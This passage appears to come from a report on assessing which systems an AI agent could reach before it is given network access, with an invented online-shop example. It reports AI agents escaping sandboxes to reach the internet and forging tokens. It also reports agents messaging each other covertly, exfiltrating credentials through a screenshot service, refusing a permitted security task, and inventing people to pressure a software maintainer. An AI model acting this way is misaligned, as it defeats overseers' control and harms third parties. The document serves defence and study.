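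This is a large effect, but OpenAI measured it on its own models and describes it as preliminary. The reduction is also relative. If an agent under research instructions strayed in 20% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or 2,000 per million runs, which would still be a lot of intrusions for a product with many users. The test used security exercises, so the rate for ordinary office work could be much lower. The result also reflects both the instructions and the software around the model, so it does not show how much an operator would gain by copying the instructions alone.

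Operators can also have a person approve risky actions. Goel rates this high for security but says it greatly reduces speed and autonomy. The joint guidance says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and its examples include outbound network connections and deletions of critical records. Such a rule would have covered the PocketOS deletion if it had applied to every deletion, not only those the agent recognised as dangerous.

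Frequent requests for approval can make the control useless, because people start to accept them without reading. @IT reports that NIST compares this with the fatigue that makes people approve fraudulent login prompts on their phones. NIST mentions an alternative called a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions beforehand and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range. For example, if Bird had approved only booking classes and joining waiting lists, the system would have blocked the agent's attempt to cancel a reservation.

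All of this depends on the operator's choices. The owner of a public system cannot tell which operators have confined their agents, and a criminal who wants to break in has no reason to confine theirs.

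## How to assess reachable systems before granting access

Before running an agent on its own network, a company can find out which systems the agent could enter. The work is mostly ordinary security testing, except that the assessor starts from the agent's machine and account instead of from outside. The procedure is only for systems the company owns or has permission to test.

### Writing the scope

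The assessor first writes down which systems to test, which to leave alone, what actions are allowed, when the work will happen and whom to call if something breaks. A system that responds on the company's network may belong to a supplier, a cloud provider or another tenant in the building. In that case, the assessor records that it responded and doesn't test it further until the owner agrees.

Even permitted testing can do damage. Lin and colleagues warn that a large network scan can degrade a service much like a deliberate flood of traffic, an attempted SQL injection can change or delete data, and a working exploit can leak data. Their university's disclosure policy prohibited destructive or excessively disruptive actions and protected testers who followed its rules. A small company can fit similar rules on one page. The most useful rule is probably to stop as soon as a weakness is proven.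 An assessor who gets into a customer database can prove access by opening one invented customer's record and doesn't need to copy the whole table.

### Listing what answers

The assessor then lists every service that responds to requests from the agent's machine, using the agent's account. A network diagram can't replace this check because it shows only how someone intended the network to be set up. The endpoint that METR exposed by accident probably wasn't on one. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test machines were offline, and a single request from one of them to an outside website would have shown that they were wrong. Anthropic concluded in July that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

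A port scanner automates most of this assessment by trying to open a connection to each port (a numbered channel on which a service can listen) at each address. Scanning 256 addresses with 65,535 ports each requires about 16.8 million attempts, which take a little under five hours at 1,000 a second. Trying only the 1,000 most common ports takes about four minutes but misses any service on a less common port. Old printers and similar equipment may need a slower scan.

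The list should also include the routes within each service, particularly old, unused ones, which an assessor who tests only the current login page would miss. PocketOS lost its database through an old endpoint at Railway. In June, OpenAI's agents took over the package store through a legacy endpoint for renewing tokens. According to OpenAI, an agent sent it a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and the endpoint returned a validly signed token.

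### Testing logins, credentials and permissions

For each endpoint on the list, the assessor sends a request without logging in and checks the response. The response is usually harmless if it only confirms that a program is running, but not if it contains settings, records or a button that restarts something.

The assessor next checks for default passwords by looking up each product's factory password and trying it once, to avoid locking the account, and then trying a password that is certainly wrong. If the server replies differently, the factory password probably worked. If the replies match, either both attempts failed or the server accepts anything, as 191 of the LiteLLM gateways did, and someone has to look at the page to tell which. This comparison might have kept ARTEMIS from reporting failed logins as successful. To find shared and reused credentials, the assessor can check the company's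 password manager for duplicates and try a credential that opens one system on the other systems in scope.

Testing authorization takes two ordinary accounts, say Ana's and Ben's. Ana creates a test record, and Ben tries to read, change and delete it by entering its number. Ben then tries an action reserved for administrators. Each action needs its own test. The gym's API, for example, blocked users from booking a class for somebody else but let anyone cancel somebody else's booking. The gym's software company could have found that fault with two invented members, without a customer losing a place. If outsiders can register, a third account with an outside address shows whether the system admits anyone who can log in.

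Finally, the assessor searches for secrets in everything the agent's account can read, including configuration files, environment variables, logs, old versions of code and the text of support tickets. The best tool is a program that runs locally and reports only each secret's location and type. An AI assistant doing the search would usually send the secrets it reads to another company's servers.

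### Calculating indirect reach

These tests show which doors are open from where the agent starts. To find out where they lead, the assessor can follow a short algorithm:

1. List the systems the agent already uses and the credentials it has. Add the factory passwords of the products on the network, since an agent can look them up.
2. Add every system that needs no credential or accepts one on the list.
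3. Add every credential the agent could read on those systems.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, let S be the set of systems the agent can enter and C the set of credentials it can use. For each system s, let A(s) be the credentials it accepts and R(s) the credentials readable there. Each round makes two updates:

S ← S ∪ {s : s needs no credential, or A(s) ∩ C ≠ ∅}

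C ← C ∪ R(s) for every s in S

Both sets can only grow, and the network is finite, so the process has to stop. With n systems, at most n rounds can add a system. A spreadsheet is enough for a small office. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) relies on the same growth by assuming that an intruder never loses access already gained. This assumption makes the calculation practical for large networks, but it can overstate the intruder's access if the owner revokes a credential during the attack.

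An administrator's account usually exposes more than an ordinary one, so a machine with both should appear twice in the list. The list should also include systems that the agent can reach only through another machine. OpenAI's agents reached the internet this way through the package store, and OpenAI now calls such routes "transitive paths". Wherever the agent could run commands on a system or make it fetch an address, the assessor should repeat the scan from that system and add any systems that respond to the list.

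Services that fetch or display web pages are easy to overlook. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one test workload used a public web tool to build a very long URL containing a page with a script, then had a public screenshot service open it. The script ran in the service's browser, collected data from other sites and wrote it onto the page, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. The agent once recovered cloud storage credentials this way. A log of the agent's own connections would presumably have shown only visits to two ordinary web tools.

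The list should also record where the agent can write. After OpenAI restricted requests to its package store, agents left messages for each other in folder names. Any place where one agent can write and another can read may let them share credentials. A company that runs several agents should therefore assess what they can reach together as well as what each can reach alone.

The result is a worst case for the listed weaknesses because the calculation assumes that the agent finds and uses every credential. Real agents often fail to do this, like the worm that Guan and colleagues tested. The result can also be too low, because it leaves out any system or weakness that the assessor missed.

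### An invented example

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers' questions. The agent is meant to use the ticket system, the help articles and an order lookup, and it has one account that works on all three. A scan from the agent's machine finds 14 services that respond. Four of these need no login, and the network switch, which connects the office's machines, still has its factory password.

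| Service | What lets the agent in | Round | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Its own account | 1 | Accept |
| Help articles | Its own account | 1 | Accept |
| Order lookup | Its own account | 1 | Fix, then accept |
| Public status page | No login needed | 1 | Accept |
| Administration console | No login needed | 1 | Fix and block |
| Metrics page | No login needed | 1 | Fix and block |
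| Shared file store | No login needed | 1 | Fix and block |
| Network switch | Factory password | 1 | Fix and block |
| Customer database | Password on the metrics page | 2 | Fix and block |
| Code repository | Key in the file store | 2 | Fix and block |
| Backup server | Password in the code repository | 3 | Fix and block |
| Payroll, email, staff wiki | Nothing found | – | Block |

The shop's programmers use the metrics page to see how busy the servers are. The page also displays the settings of the program it monitors, including the address, username and password of the customer database. Suppose a customer asks about a 2019 order that the order lookup doesn't show. The agent checks which other systems respond, opens the metrics page, logs in to the database with that password and searches for the order. The metrics program only needed the number of open connections, but the account on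 the metrics page can read every table, so the agent now has access to the names, addresses and purchases of every customer.

By the third round, the agent can enter 11 of the 14 services, and the fourth round adds none. The agent cannot log in to payroll, but the backup server holds a copy of the previous night's payroll data. A list of systems can therefore understate what an agent can read, so the assessor should also note what data each system contains.

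The backup server also holds a copy of the customer database. If the shop only put a login on the metrics page and changed the database password, the agent could still enter nine services and read the customer records by going from the file store to the code repository and then to the backups. The assessor should rerun the algorithm for each proposed repair before considering a path closed.

The shop decides whether to block, fix or accept each service by asking whether the agent needs it and whether it has a fault. The agent doesn't need ten of the 14 services, so a firewall rule blocks its access to them. Seven of those ten also need a repair, such as a new login, a changed password or a revoked key, because staff laptops, intruders and the company's next agent might still reach them. The shop should repair the switch first if it enforces the firewall rule, because anyone with the switch's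 factory password could remove the rule.

The order lookup is one of the three intended systems, but the test with two accounts shows that it returns any order to anyone who enters its number. The shop changes it to return only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket. The status page is open on purpose, so the shop leaves it open and records who made that decision and when to review it.

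When the assessor repeats the scan, four services respond. The agent can still read every ticket assigned to it. Customers sometimes type passwords into tickets, and they can also write instructions that the agent might follow. The shop may accept these risks because an agent that cannot read tickets is no use to it, but such instructions can now lead the agent to misuse only four services instead of 11.

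### Repeating the assessment

A new tool, credential, service or firewall rule can open a new path. If each change has a 1% chance of doing so and an organization makes 20 changes a week, the chance of at least one new path within four weeks is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Switching to a more capable model is also a reason to repeat the assessment, because the new model may find a path that the previous one missed.

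In September, after OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its research systems, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the domain-name directory, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Most companies lack comparable monitoring, but the shop could run a small scan every night and send an alert if a fifth service answers.

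### People, scanners and agents as assessors

In the university study, people produced the most reliable reports. A person can also decide who should see each customer's order, which is the hard part of testing authorization. But hiring professionals after every change is too expensive.

A conventional scanner can run every night and is good at finding open ports, outdated software and known default passwords. It is poor at finding authorization flaws, because a page showing a stranger's order looks like any other valid page. False alarms are a problem even when the error rate is low. Suppose a scanner runs 200 checks on each of the shop's 14 services and 1% give a false alarm, producing about 28 false reports. If it also finds the three faulty open services and the factory password, seven of every eight reports are false.

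False alarms waste time and lead people to ignore later alarms. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives. As a result, Anthropic admits, some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

An AI agent can interpret an unfamiliar page, try a credential from one system on another and work on several machines at once. One such agent, ARTEMIS, ran up to eight sub-agents in parallel, though it raised more false alarms than the professionals in the same study. Of the six other agents in the study, three reported mainly the kinds of weakness a scanner would find, and three reported nothing, two of them because they refused the task. An owner who saw only an empty report could have mistaken a refusal for a secure network, so someone should check the log of what the agent did.

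The agent doing the assessment is also a risk. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 popular open-source tools that use agents for security testing. An attacker who controlled the system under test could place misleading material there and almost always get an agent to open a connection that let the attacker run commands on the tool's own infrastructure. The method worked even with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and did not depend on planting explicit instructions. With ten of the 12 tools, the attacker could go on to take over the operator's computer. Three of those tools had no sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to escape from.

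Pasquini and most of his colleagues work for the security company Cracken, which has an interest in the subject. An owner who tests only the company's own machines can still encounter a hostile target, because an intruder may already be on the network. One of the file servers that ARTEMIS found at the university was hosting malware. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing such a tool on the assumption that its model will behave maliciously, and limiting what it can damage. For the shop, that would mean running the assessing agent on a disposable machine that holds only test accounts, storing the key for the AI provider elsewhere, and having a person watch.

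An assessing agent may also leave its scope without any attacker's help. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which seven models made 122 attempts at simulated networks, with internet access to download tools. In ten of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. In the university study, no agent left its scope, but those agents used older models and had a written list of permitted addresses. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

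A reasonable approach is to run a scanner every night, use a supervised agent after larger changes, and have a person confirm findings and test authorization. The evidence for this is limited, since the only study in this report that compared agents with people on a working network involved one university and models from 2025.

### What published methods cover

Most of the procedure is older than AI agents. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) divides an assessment into planning, execution and follow-up. It recommends written rules of engagement that set out what testers may do and to which systems. It also cautions that vulnerability scanners can have a high false positive rate and that someone with expertise should interpret the results. In the guide's model of penetration testing, testers return to discovery after each successful attack,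 which amounts to running the indirect reach algorithm by hand.

The *Web Security Testing Guide* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security, has separate tests for default credentials and for bypassing authorization in web applications. It recommends using at least two users to check whether one can open another's records. OWASP's 2023 list of the ten main API security risks ranks missing authorization checks on individual records first and poor inventory, which includes forgotten old versions of an API, ninth.

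NIST's and OWASP's guides explain how to find and confirm a weakness, but neither was written for a company about to connect an agent. The assessor has to choose the agent's machine as the starting point and include everything the agent's tools can contact.

Governments also help organisations find systems they have exposed. The American agency CISA has offered free scans of internet-facing systems to public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure for years. AISI encourages organisations of all kinds to sign up for the UK National Cyber Security Centre's free Early Warning service, which checks the addresses and domain names they register against reports of attacks and vulnerabilities. Both services are worth having, but they rely on what is visible or known outside the organisation. If the shop's other 13 services are on a private network, an outside scan will find only the status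 page.

### What AI developers now check before a test

Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, the test environment can connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment. The tester verifies this before every evaluation. The model then looks for weaknesses in its own sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise this search, which runs without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox.

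Anthropic also wants the prompt to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, but the claim would be false, and the model may conclude that the real systems it sees are part of a simulation.

Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved within the permitted scope. In Anthropic's replica of one of its incidents, the only solution lay outside that scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. AISI has added a similar check because a faulty prompt in some of its July runs led the agent to believe that it could not finish without going beyond the intended task. But the agent also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions,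 so the check would have prevented only part of the problem.

OpenAI has moved towards testing the whole environment. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires controls that prevent a single compromised workload or service from opening a way to the internet on its own. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes one of the guidelines, which is to red-team (attack in order to find weaknesses) "all services that the model could touch during training", including the internet cache. Scanning from the agent's machine and following every service that responds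 applies the same principle.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that during this testing, the company's own agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. By November, the company thought responsible frontier training should have no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

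All of these are the developers' own rules, and their main purpose is to contain models that run without normal safeguards. Anthropic exempts customers who use its safeguarded models. The shop doesn't need a second sandbox, but it can easily check that its agent can do the job, for example by giving it 20 old tickets and counting how many it can answer with its three systems. If four require orders from before 2020, the shop should add those orders to the lookup or give the agent a way to pass such tickets to a person. Otherwise the agent will regularly meet the kind of obstacle that came before many of the known break-ins.

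### What a clean result does not prove

A single assessor may miss most of the weaknesses. The ten professionals at the university found 49 between them, but only two of those were found by most of the group. On average, each professional found about seven, or 14% of the 49, and the most successful found 13. If an assessor has an independent 14% chance of noticing each weakness, they have about a 47% chance of missing all the weaknesses in a network with five. The shop's 14 services would get much closer attention than 8,000 machines did in ten hours, so the detection rate should be far higher, but nobody can know it in advance.

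The shop can test the assessor by planting a few harmless weaknesses, such as a dummy service with a default password, without mentioning them. An assessor who usually finds half of such weaknesses has only a 3% chance of finding five out of five. Finding them all is good evidence of competence, but only for weaknesses like the planted ones.

A test also covers only the situations somebody thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the four incidents. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. Similarly, the shop's assessment shows what the agent could enter, but little about what the agent would do when a customer's question has no easy answer.

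A test can miss routes that open after it is finished. A programmer may accidentally publish a working key the next morning, much as 14 Hugging Face users' credentials ended up in a public dataset, and an agent with any path to the internet can use that key. A test can also miss existing routes that nobody knows about. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths in its package store on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. A check of those paths that day would presumably have found no problems, but on 8 July agents reached the internet through the same store by exploiting a different flaw.
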